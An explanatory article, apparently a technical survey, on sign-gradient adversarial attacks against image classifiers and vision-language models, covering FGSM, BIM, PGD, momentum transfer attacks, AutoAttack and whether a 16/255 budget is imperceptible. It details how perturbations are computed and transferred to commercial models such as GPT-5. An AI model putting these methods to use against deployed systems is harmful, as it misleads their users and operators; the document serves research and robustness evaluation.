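# Sign-gradient image attacks with a budget of 16/255, and whether their changes are imperceptible

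## Images as numbers, adversarial examples and the limit of 16

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, or one the attacker has chosen. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case, a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled the original correctly, but labelled it a gibbon with high confidence after a faint computed pattern was added.

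A common way to make adversarial examples is to change every colour value in small steps, up or down according to the sign of a gradient, and clip the result so that no value ends up more than a fixed amount from its original value. That amount is the budget, often written ε (epsilon). Current work usually uses a budget of 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and many papers call the resulting changes imperceptible.

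### The scale from 0 to 255

A digital colour image is an array of whole numbers. W3C's *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)*, the 2025 version of the standard for a common image file format, describes an image as a rectangular grid of pixels. Each pixel of an ordinary colour image holds three numbers, for the intensities of red, green and blue. A pixel is black when all three are zero and white when all three are at their maximum. The maximum is 2^b − 1, where b is the number of bits used to store each number. With eight bits, each number can take 256 values, from 0 to 255.

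A 224 by 224 photograph, a common input size for image models, has 50,176 pixels and 150,528 colour values, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Papers often use "pixel" to mean either a whole pixel or a single colour value. The budget applies to each colour value separately, so the three values of one pixel can each rise or fall by the full amount.

Researchers usually divide the values by 255 before any calculation, which puts them between 0 and 1. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, their report on a 2017 contest that Google Brain organised, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain that a budget of 16/255 on this smaller scale equals 16 on the 8-bit scale. As a decimal it is about 0.063, and all three notations are in use. For the same limit, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) write ε = 16 in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained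 Detail Targeting*, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) write ε = 16/255 in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*. The limit is 6.3% of the full range, whatever value a colour starts from, so a dark value of 10 may rise to 26.

### Attacks, and how researchers count their success

If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, the perturbation is the value-by-value difference δ = x′ − x. For the photograph above, δ is a list of 150,528 numbers, which can be positive or negative.

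Published definitions of "adversarial example" differ on how closely the altered image must resemble the original. The US standards institute NIST (2025) requires similarity by some measure of distance, while Wiyatno and colleagues require the input to resemble a valid one "to a human". If the definition requires resemblance to the human eye, the claim "adversarial examples look unchanged" is true by definition and needs no evidence. It is safer to count any image altered on purpose to mislead a model as an adversarial example, however visible the alteration, and to measure the visibility separately. Kurakin and colleagues also use the term for an altered image that the model still classifies correctly, since an attack can fail.

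To find a useful perturbation, an attacker needs a measure of how badly the model is doing, and the loss provides one. A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and the probabilities sum to 1. The loss is a single number computed from these probabilities, and developers minimize it when they train the model. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. Raising the loss makes an error more likely but does not guarantee one.

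The gradient with respect to the input gives the rate at which the loss changes when each colour value rises slightly and the others stay fixed. It has 150,528 entries, one per colour value. An attack uses this gradient to change the image while the model's internal parameters stay fixed, whereas training holds the images fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the parameters.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, so the attacker raises the loss for the correct label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the label in advance and lowers the loss for that label. Targeted attacks are harder. The team that won both attack tracks in the 2017 contest fooled the competing defences 78% of the time with its untargeted entry and obtained the chosen label 40% of the time with its targeted entry.

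Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access and computes the model's gradients directly, so very small changes can be enough to fool it. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made the classifier Inception v3 mislabel photographs by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of 1 on the 0–255 scale.

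The target is often a commercial system whose gradients outsiders cannot compute. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead computes the perturbation as a white-box attack on other models they have access to, called surrogates or substitutes, and then tries the finished image on the target. This sometimes works because different models tend to share weaknesses. Kurakin and colleagues report that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of adversarial examples transfer, depending on the models and the data. A white-box success rate therefore predicts little about the transfer success rate at the same budget.

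The attack success rate is the share of altered images on which the target model makes the kind of error the attacker wanted. For classifiers, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any label other than the true one, and a targeted attack succeeds if it gives the label the attacker chose. However, the untargeted score in the 2017 contest did not exclude images that a defence would have misclassified without any attack.

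Attacks on models that answer in sentences need a looser criterion for success, and success rates are comparable only if they use the same criterion. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy had the target model describe both the altered image and a second image whose content they wanted it to report, and counted a success when an automatic similarity score between the two descriptions reached 0.3. By this criterion, one version of their attack succeeded on 97% of images against OpenAI's GPT-5, but the description of the altered image matched all three keywords assigned to the second image in only 22% of cases.

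### The l-infinity norm and the box it allows

A norm condenses a whole perturbation into one number for its size. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change made to any single colour value:

‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

A budget of 16 means this maximum may not exceed 16. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, any number of pixels may change, each by up to the limit.

Other norms measure the change differently. The l0 norm counts how many values changed, regardless of the size of each change. Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead, so a pixel with one altered colour counts the same as a pixel with three. The l1 norm adds up the absolute changes. The l2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an l2 limit, a large change to one value leaves less for the rest of the image, whereas an l-infinity limit of 16 lets each value change by up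 to 16 independently of the others.

The allowed set is therefore a box. The attacker can change each colour value to anything from 16 below its original value to 16 above, independently of the others. That gives up to 33 whole values per colour channel of each pixel, including the original. There are fewer near the ends of the scale, because values must stay between 0 and 255. A value of 250, for example, can range only from 234 to 255, which leaves 22. A single mid-range pixel can take 33³, or 35,937, different colours. For a 224×224 image with no values near the ends, the number of allowed images has more than 228,000 digits.

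Three cases show what the definition allows. The sizes below are for a 224×224 colour image in which no value is clipped at 0 or 255, with l1 and l2 on the 0–1 scale.

| Change | Pixels changed (l0) | l1 | l2 | Largest change (0–255) | Within a budget of 16? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value rises by 16 | 50,176 | 9,445 | 24.3 | 16 | Yes |
| One red value rises by 17 | 1 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 17 | No |
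| Every value moves by 16, up or down in an arbitrary pattern | 50,176 | 9,445 | 24.3 | 16 | Yes |

The first change brightens the whole image uniformly and is inside the box. The second changes only one of the 150,528 values, a single colour in one pixel, but is outside the box because it exceeds the limit by one level. The third is inside the box and covers a huge number of possible images, since each value can go up or down regardless of its neighbours. The pattern could be a fine checkerboard, random speckle, broad stripes or the outline of a letter. All of these have the same size as the uniform brightening under every norm in the table.

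### How large a change of 16 is

The l2 figure for the first and third cases comes from multiplying the change per value by the square root of the number of values: 16/255 × √150,528 ≈ 24.3. It grows with the size of the picture, so it is a poor guide for comparing images of different dimensions. Engineers more often use the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which averages over the image:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

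The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is calculated from the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared change per colour value on the 0–255 scale. It is measured in decibels (dB), and a higher PSNR means a smaller average difference. If every value changes by 16, the MSE is 256 and the PSNR is about 24 dB. This is the lowest PSNR possible within the budget, because no value can change by more than 16. Halving the budget raises this minimum by about 6 dB.

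| Budget (0–255) | Budget (0–1) | Whole values allowed per colour, at most | l2 norm if every value moves by the full budget | PSNR in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.016 | 9 | 6.1 | 36.1 dB |
| 8 | 0.031 | 17 | 12.2 | 30.1 dB |
| 16 | 0.063 | 33 | 24.3 | 24.0 dB |

Attacks usually change an image less than the budget allows. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured the PSNR of several attacks on 224×224 images, all with a budget of 16/255, and found values from 25.6 to 30.2 dB. Their own method had the highest PSNR, which is about that of an image in which every value has changed by 8.

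Zhao and colleagues report l1 and l2 figures of 0.038 and 0.044 for their attack at the same budget. These must be averages per colour value, since a sum over a whole photograph would run into the thousands. They correspond to typical changes of about 10 or 11 levels out of the permitted 16. The method their attack improves on had an l1 figure of 0.030, or about 8 levels, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the increase to fuller use of the allowed set. For SSA-CWA, an attack from 2023, they measured 0.059 and 0.060, or about 15 levels, so nearly every value in those images changes by close to the limit. Two papers that both state "ε = 16" can therefore report images whose average changes differ by a factor of two.

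A budget of 16 guarantees that no stored colour value changes by more than 16, so the PSNR is at least 24 dB. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy write that the budget "bounds the change to any single pixel value and thus keeps" the altered image "visually indistinguishable" from the original. The claim of visual indistinguishability concerns human vision and does not follow from the definition of the norm. Carlini and Wagner, whose attacks use three of these norms, were more cautious. They wrote that no distance measure perfectly matches human judgement of similarity, and they declined to say which is best.

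Few researchers seem to have checked whether pixel norms match human perception. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers on adversarial attacks and found that 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, used norms on pixel values. Of those 27, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception well, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) disputes the assumption, arguing that closeness in such a norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that the norms are still standard and that their relationship to perception is still "not straightforward".

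## How the attack works: sign steps and projection

The attacker searches the box of permitted images for one with a high loss. The box holds too many images to try one by one, so the attacker uses the sign of the gradient to decide whether to raise or lower each colour value.

### The fast gradient sign method

In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attacker computes the gradient once and moves every colour value by the full budget. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the method from a linear approximation of the loss. Let L(x) be the loss of the image x for its correct label, and let g be the gradient at x. For a small perturbation δ,

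L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, where g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

L(x) is fixed, so the attacker needs to make g·δ as large as possible while keeping every |δᵢ| ≤ ε. Each δᵢ appears in only one term of the sum and in only one constraint, which means that the attacker can choose each one separately. The term gᵢδᵢ can be at most ε|gᵢ|. It reaches that maximum when δᵢ is +ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one. If gᵢ is zero, any permitted δᵢ is equally good, as *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) points out, and FGSM leaves that value alone because the sign of zero is zero. The solution is therefore

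δ = ε·sign(g), with a gain of g·δ = ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁

The predicted gain is the budget multiplied by the l1 norm of the gradient. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) uses the same identity to derive sign-based methods for training networks. In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the chosen label and subtracts the sign step.

An l2 budget instead limits the perturbation's total length to r. The best perturbation then points along the gradient itself: δ = r·g/‖g‖₂, with a gain of r‖g‖₂. Colour values with large gradients receive most of the change. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) treats the sign step and the gradient step as steepest descent under two different measures of step length. The table compares the two steps for a single pixel with made-up gradients. Both perturbations have an l2 length of 27.7.

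| | Red | Green | Blue | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (loss per level) | 0.030 | −0.010 | 0.002 | |
| Sign step, ε = 16 | +16 | −16 | +16 | 0.67 |
| Gradient step of equal l2 length | +26.2 | −8.7 | +1.7 | 0.88 |

The gradient step increases the loss more, but it moves the red value ten levels past the l-infinity budget. The sign step stays within the budget and changes blue as much as red, even though blue barely affects the loss.

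Goodfellow and colleagues used the l1 formula to explain why small changes can have large effects. In a linear model, the score for a label is a weighted sum of the n input values. If the weights have an average magnitude of m, a sign perturbation raises the score by εmn. With m = 0.0001 per level and ε = 16, moving one value of average weight raises the score by 0.0016. Moving every value in the direction that raises the score adds 1.25 for a 28×28 grey image, which has 784 values, and about 241 for a 224×224 colour photograph, which has 150,528. No value moves by more than 16 levels in any of these cases. The gain grows in proportion to n only if m stays the same. If a model had a hundred times more inputs but weights a hundred times smaller, the perturbation would raise its score by the same amount as before.

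Random noise that moves every value up or down by 16 is much weaker than the sign perturbation, although the two differ only in their pattern of signs. The expected change in the score is zero, because the contributions tend to cancel. With weights of equal size, the typical change for the photograph is 16 × 0.0001 × √150,528, or about 0.62, compared with 241 for the sign perturbation.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression with two labels. The loss depends on the image only through a weighted sum of its pixels, so the gradient has the same signs everywhere in the box, and one step reaches the corner with the highest loss. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% after an FGSM step of a quarter of the full pixel range, or about 64 levels. They noted that people can still read digits altered this much,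 since the originals are almost purely black and white.

### Why one step can fail

The linear approximation is accurate near the original image, but a step of 16 levels may go beyond that region. Suppose that when one colour value moves by d levels, the loss changes by 0.11d − 0.01d². The gradient at the start is +0.11 per level, so FGSM raises the value by 16, for a predicted gain of 1.76. But the loss peaks at d = 5.5, with a gain of 0.30, and then falls. At d = 16 it is 0.80 below its starting level, so the model does better on the attacked image than on the original, even though the attacker followed the gradient correctly.

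Real networks have many such curves at once, because changing one colour value also alters the gradients of the others. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports successful perturbations that pointed against the original gradient, and the correlation with that gradient weakened as perturbations grew. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) shows how much less often an attack succeeds when it ignores these changes in the gradient. With full access to the classifier Inception v3 and a budget of 16, one FGSM step fooled it on 72.3% of images, while ten smaller steps fooled it on all of them. The single step's success rate even fell as the budget grew, which could not happen if the loss were linear.

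### The basic iterative method, line by line

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, proposed repeating the sign step with a smaller step size, written α (alpha). They named this the basic iterative method (BIM), and other papers call it I-FGSM. Starting from a copy of the original image x, the attacker repeats five operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
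2. Replace each entry of the gradient with its sign: +1, −1 or 0.
3. Multiply the signs by α and add them to the current image.
4. Clip each value to the range from x − ε to x + ε.
5. Clip each value to the range from 0 to 255.

As a formula, with x_t for the image after t steps,

x_{t+1} = Clip(x_t + α·sign(∇L(x_t)))

where ∇L(x_t) is the gradient at the current image and Clip covers both clipping operations. Because the attacker recomputes the gradient at every step, each linear approximation only has to hold over a distance of α. The budget, by contrast, always refers to the original image. If the attacker clipped each new image to within 16 of the previous one, the total change could grow without limit as the steps accumulated.

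In the example with the curved loss, BIM with α = 1 raises the value to 5 in five steps. The gradient there is still slightly positive, so the sixth step raises the value to 6. The gradient at 6 is negative, so the value then alternates between 5 and 6 for as long as the attack runs. It never equals 5.5, where the loss peaks, but the loss stays within 0.0025 of the maximum.

### Clipping as projection

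Clipping is an instance of a general operation, projection, which replaces a point outside a permitted set with the nearest point inside it. For most sets this takes some work, but for a box it is simple. The squared distance between a proposed image u and a permitted image z is

(z₁ − u₁)² + (z₂ − u₂)² + … + (zₙ − uₙ)²

and the box limits each zᵢ separately, so the attacker can minimise each term without regard to the rest. If uᵢ lies inside its interval, the best choice is zᵢ = uᵢ and the distance is zero. If uᵢ lies outside, the best choice is the nearer end of the interval. That is exactly what clipping does. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, state the equivalence for the box that combines the budget with the 0–255 scale.

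The budget and the valid range of 0 to 255 combine into one interval per colour value, from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(255, xᵢ + ε). Clipping to the two limits in either order gives the same result, because the original value satisfies both and so their intervals always overlap. Projection under the l-infinity budget clips each value independently, whereas projection onto an l2 ball shrinks every entry of the perturbation by the same factor if the whole perturbation is too long.

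### Twenty steps at a budget of 16

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio set α = 1 and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps. Both expressions equal 20 at ε = 16. Smaller budgets get 1.25ε steps (5 for ε = 4, 10 for ε = 8), and larger budgets get ε + 4. They chose the rule by rough judgement, to let values reach the edge of the box without using too much computation. The table follows five colour values through the 20 steps.

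| Original value | Signs of the gradient | After 5 steps | After 16 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Always + | 133 | 144 | 144 |
| 250 | Always + | 255 | 255 | 255 |
| 10 | Always − | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 128 | Alternating, + first | 129 | 128 | 128 |
| 128 | + for 18 steps, then − | 133 | 144 | 142 |

With a constant positive sign, a value of 128 reaches its limit of 144 at step 16, and clipping cancels the last four steps. A value of 250 could rise to 266 under the budget alone, but it stops at 255 after five steps. A value with alternating signs returns to its original level after every second step, so it is unchanged after all twenty steps, whereas FGSM would have moved it by 16.

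The last row shows that clipping discards the overshoot. Eighteen steps up and two down would give a net rise of 16 without clipping, but clipping keeps the value at 144 during steps 17 and 18, so the two steps down bring it to 142.

Gradient signs that alternate between steps are one reason two attacks with the same budget can change an image by different amounts on average. Only pixel values whose gradients keep the same sign change by the full budget.

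### Random starts and restarts

BIM always starts at the original image, so it always climbs towards the same peak of the loss. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point in the box, adding a random amount between −ε and +ε to every colour value. They called the attack projected gradient descent, or PGD, and the name stuck. In their report on the 2017 competition, Kurakin and colleagues describe the name as "somewhat confusing". The term already referred to a broader method of optimisation, and BIM also uses gradients and projection, so the name does not distinguish PGD from BIM, which differs only in its starting point. The name is also imprecise because each step uses the sign of the gradient, not the gradient itself. Lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania use the more accurate "projected steepest descent".

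*Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020), a software library of attacks, includes an option to turn off PGD's random start. With the option off, the attack is BIM but is still called PGD, so readers cannot tell from a paper that reports only "PGD" whether the attack began at a random point.

A random start also changes how many steps the attack needs. A value of 128 may begin at 112, and if its gradient is always positive, it must rise 32 levels to reach 144. Twenty steps of 1 would take it only to 132. Attackers who start at random therefore tend to use larger steps or more of them.

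The attacker can repeat the procedure from several random points and keep the best result. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), most attacks benefit from such restarts, especially against models trained to resist attack, because the search covers more of the box. Mądry and colleagues' results for one such model, a classifier of MNIST handwritten digits, show the size of the effect with a budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, or about 77 levels. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

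| Attack | Steps | Starts | Gradients computed per image | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

This model's error rate was 4.4% under FGSM and 10.7% in the longest PGD test, so testing with FGSM alone would have understated its error rate under attack.

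Mądry and colleagues also asked whether PGD comes close to the worst image in the box. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at many points far apart, but their final losses were tightly grouped, with none much higher than the rest. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. As they acknowledged, the experiment cannot rule out an isolated peak that gradient steps rarely reach, since all the runs used the same kind of step.

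### Choosing the step size

The step size and the number of steps together determine how far a value can move. The table gives some published settings on the 0–255 scale. The last column shows the greatest distance a value could move if it were never clipped, divided by the budget. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs.

| Source | ε | α | Steps | Start | Greatest travel ÷ ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
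| Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, photographs | 16 | 1 | 20 | Original | 1.25 |
| Dong and colleagues, photographs | 16 | 1.6 | 10 | Original | 1 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, training | 8 | 2 | 7 | Random | 1.75 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, hardest test | 8 | 2 | 20 | Random | 5 |

If the steps are too small or too few, values cannot reach the edge of the box, while overly large steps make the attack jump over peaks. In the curved example above, a step of 8 takes the value from 0 to 8, past the peak. The next step takes it back to 0, so the attacker has gained nothing after every second step.

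Dong and colleagues set α = ε/T, where T is the number of steps. The step sizes then add up to exactly ε, so a value that starts at the original can't leave the budget and needs clipping only to stay between 0 and 255. But a value reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. With ten steps of 1.6, a single step in the wrong direction leaves it 12.8 from the original instead of 16. Tao and colleagues (2025) add that the attacker must fix the number of steps in advance under this rule, because running the attack for longer means restarting it with a smaller α.

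According to Mądry and colleagues, a practical reason to use signs is that they make the step size easier to choose. Gradients can differ greatly in scale between models, images and steps, so the same multiple of the raw gradient might move a value by a thousandth of a level in one case and by a hundred levels in another. A sign step with α = 2 always moves a value by two levels, unless the gradient is exactly zero.

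### Momentum

BIM is strong against the model that supplies the gradients, but its images often transfer poorly to other models. Dong and colleagues, who won both attack tracks of the 2017 competition, added a memory of earlier gradients. Their method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total m:

m_{t+1} = μ·m_t + ∇L(x_t) / ‖∇L(x_t)‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t + α·sign(m_{t+1}), with α = ε/T

The attacker divides each new gradient by its l1 norm, because gradients vary in scale between steps and one large gradient could otherwise dominate the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step, and setting it to 0 gives BIM. Dong and colleagues found that transfer was best around μ = 1, where the total m is the sum of all the scaled gradients so far.

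Suppose the scaled gradients of one colour value over four steps are proportional to +3, −1, +2 and −1. BIM follows the sign of each gradient, so the value moves up, down, up and down, and ends where it started. MI-FGSM follows the sign of the running total, which is positive at every step (3, 2, 4 and 3), so the value rises each time. With α = 1.6, it gains 6.4 levels.

In Dong and colleagues' tests at ε = 16, images computed on Inception v3 also fooled a related classifier, Inception v4, in 28.2% of cases with FGSM, 22.8% with BIM and 48.8% with MI-FGSM. BIM and MI-FGSM both fooled Inception v3 itself every time. Dong and colleagues conclude that BIM overfits by climbing into peaks that exist only in the surrogate's loss, whereas momentum carries the image past some of them. They also note that steadier directions produce perturbations with a larger l2 norm, which alone may help transfer.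 If so, part of momentum's advantage comes from using more of the same budget, and the altered images differ more from the originals on average.

### What the sign throws away

The sign keeps the direction of each gradient entry and discards its size. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) points out that with two values a sign step has only eight possible directions. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, calculated the angle between a gradient and its sign. If no entry is zero,

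cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√n · ‖g‖₂)

The angle between the gradient and its sign vector is zero only when all the gradient's entries have the same magnitude. It is 33.7° for a gradient of (0.5, 0.1) and 40° for the red, green and blue example in the first table of this section. If the entries of a long gradient followed a normal distribution, the angle would be about 37°.

The derivation of FGSM shows that the sign step is the best possible, but only for a single step that uses up the whole budget. An attack with many small steps has more freedom, because the budget limits only the total change, so a single step can change a pixel by more than α. Cheng and colleagues exploit this by scaling the raw gradient to the same l2 length as the sign step, adding it to the image and clipping the result. They report that this improved untargeted transfer attacks by 9.5% on average and by up to 27.5%. *Staircase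 Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* (2021) keeps the signs but groups the gradient entries by magnitude and gives each group its own step size.

*The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) traces the instability of sign attacks to their step sizes. The sign of a gradient entry gᵢ can be written as gᵢ/|gᵢ|, so a sign step of α is an ordinary gradient step with a step size of α/|gᵢ|. Near a peak the gradient approaches zero, so this step size grows when it should shrink, and the value bounces back and forth as it did between 5 and 6 in the curved example. Tao, Dai and colleagues prevent each colour value's step size from increasing. At each step t, they use the smallest value of 1/|mᵢ| up to and including that step, where mᵢ is the momentum entry. They also shrink all steps in proportion to 1/√t.

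They prove that the average of the images produced this way approaches the maximum loss at a rate of 1/√T, provided that the loss is concave (shaped like a single dome) throughout the box. They regard this as a mild assumption because the box is small. However, Mądry and colleagues found many separate peaks inside the boxes they studied, with lower loss in between, which a concave function cannot have. The proof removes a known flaw of sign steps in an idealised setting, but does not show that the attack finds the worst image for a real network.

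The experimental evidence is also open to more than one reading, though it shows that more steps do not necessarily make a transfer attack stronger. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Inception v3 as the target and a budget of 16, Tao and colleagues found that the transfer success of BIM fell from 37.1% after 2 steps to 15.5% after 20. They attribute the fall to step sizes that do not decay, while Dong and colleagues had attributed a similar decline to overfitting to the surrogate. A falling transfer rate fits both explanations, because a better optimiser could also overfit more. Separating them would require tracking the loss on the surrogate as well.

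AdaMI, the method in the 2025 paper by Tao and colleagues, replaces the sign with an adaptive scale. It divides each momentum entry by the square root of a running average of its past squared values. An entry that has become small compared with its history produces a small step, whereas the sign would produce a full one. These steps no longer have a fixed maximum size, so clipping to the budget becomes essential again.

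### Rounding to whole numbers

The attack treats colour values as continuous, but an 8-bit image file can store only whole numbers. Steps of 1.6, random starts and scaled gradients all produce fractions, which the attacker has to round before saving the file. An attack that worked on the fractional image may then fail on the saved one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio avoided this problem by changing colour values in steps of 1 (α = 1), so the values stayed whole.

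*DMS* (2024) describes three common ways to convert pixel values to whole numbers: rounding up, dropping the fraction and rounding to the nearest whole number. Dropping the fraction darkens the image by about half a level on average. The paper proposes using the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down, so that rounding helps the attack.

Rounding pixel values to whole levels keeps the change within the budget if the budget is a whole number of levels. With a budget of 16, a value of 128 can move between 112 and 144, and any fraction in that range rounds to a whole number in that range. Rounding can slightly exceed a budget written as a short decimal. Some papers use ε = 0.031, which is about 7.9 levels, so a change at that limit rounds to 8.

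Rounding is less likely to make an attack fail when the perturbation is large. Rounding to the nearest level moves each value by at most 0.5. Under the linear approximation, this lowers the loss by at most 0.5‖g‖₁, which is 1/32 of the FGSM gain at ε = 16 but half of the gain at ε = 1. The actual reduction is usually much smaller, because rounding errors go in both directions and mostly cancel. Carlini and Wagner report that rounding rarely affects FGSM at a budget of a tenth of the range. It did affect their own, much smaller perturbations, which they sometimes had to repair with a further search over whole numbers. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) explains that such attacks are fragile because they stop just past the boundary between two labels, and rounding can push the image back across it.

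### What the method guarantees, and why a failed attack proves little

The final clipping guarantees that every colour value is within ε of the original, even if the gradients are wrong or the signs are random. Resizing the image or saving it as a JPEG afterwards changes the colour values again and may move some of them outside the budget.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio say explicitly that the method does not guarantee a successful attack. It also does not guarantee that the result has the highest loss in the box. Nor does it guarantee that the changes are invisible, because no part of the calculation measures what a person can see. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio kept to budgets of 16 or less partly because, in their own judgement, people would notice at most a little noise.

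A single image inside the box that the model misclassifies proves that the model is vulnerable there. If an attack fails, either no such image exists or the search missed it. Researchers often report a model's "robust accuracy", its accuracy under a particular PGD attack, but *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that this number depends heavily on the attack's settings.

One cause of failure is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless without moving the boundaries between labels by much. Images that fool the model are still in the box, but following the gradients no longer finds them. Kurakin and colleagues note in their competition report that such defences remain highly vulnerable to transfer attacks, which use gradients from a different model.

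Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified further causes in PGD itself. With a fixed step size, the loss often levels off after a few steps, so running the attack for longer adds little. Also, when a model gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the step leaves the image unchanged. A developer can cause this, by accident or on purpose, by multiplying all of the model's raw scores by a large number, which doesn't change its predicted labels.

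Their improved version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, the first three checks come after steps 22, 41 and 57. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving and the step size has not been cut recently, Auto-PGD halves the step size and continues from the best image so far. Croce and Hein also designed a new loss, which is the highest wrong label's score minus the correct label's score, divided by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged.

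They combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the new loss
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients

Under AutoAttack, a model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested 49 models from published defences that do not use randomness. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than published for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 and by more than 30 for 8.

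Testing a defence with a single attack can be misleading. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, close to its 93.52% without any attack, but the full AutoAttack package reduced it to zero. The adaptive step size did not help there, and the choice of loss made the difference. For the models of Mądry and colleagues, AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy by only 1.1 points on MNIST and 3.0 on CIFAR-10, so the original PGD results were fairly close to AutoAttack's. On the MNIST model, the strongest of the package's four attacks was Square Attack, which is outside the class of gradient attacks that their conjecture covered.

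AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robustness, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Croce and Hein themselves recommend it as a minimum test and do not claim it finds every weakness. Only a mathematical proof can rule out images an attack has missed. For one MNIST model in their study, a proof shows that the model classifies at least 93.32% of the test digits correctly under every perturbation within the budget. AutoAttack lowered that model's accuracy to 93.96%, so a better attack could lower it by at most another 0.64 points.

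## How 16 became the usual budget

The budget of 16 comes from a 2016 paper by Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio, who judged by eye how much noise was acceptable. A year later the three organised a competition with 16 as its largest budget, and 16 became a common setting for transfer attacks. The first paper on sign-gradient attacks had used a much smaller budget, for a reason that had little to do with human vision.

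### The precision of an image file

Goodfellow and colleagues argued for the l-infinity norm from the precision of the input. An 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than one level, or 1/255 of the full range. Two images that differ by less than that would be identical once stored, so a classifier has no good reason to label them differently. The condition has to hold for every colour value separately, so it is natural to limit the largest change.

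Taken literally, the argument covers only changes of less than one level. The budget in their ImageNet example, the panda photograph, was right at that limit, at one level on the 0–255 scale. They gave it as 0.007 and explained that this was the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. Multiplying 0.007 by 255 would wrongly suggest nearly two levels.

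A budget of 16 is sixteen times larger, and the precision argument does not apply to it. The argument would hold only for images with about four bits per colour, which have 16 shades each of red, green and blue, spaced 17 levels apart. An ordinary photograph has 256 shades of each, so it can record a change of 16 levels without loss.

For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues relied instead on the digits staying readable. Each pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, so they expected a classifier to cope with a budget of a quarter of the range, as people can. For CIFAR-10 they used 0.1 without giving a reason, and because they had rescaled those images first, the figure does not convert directly into levels. The paper therefore based one budget on the limit of what a file can store and another on whether the image stays readable, neither of which measures what people notice.

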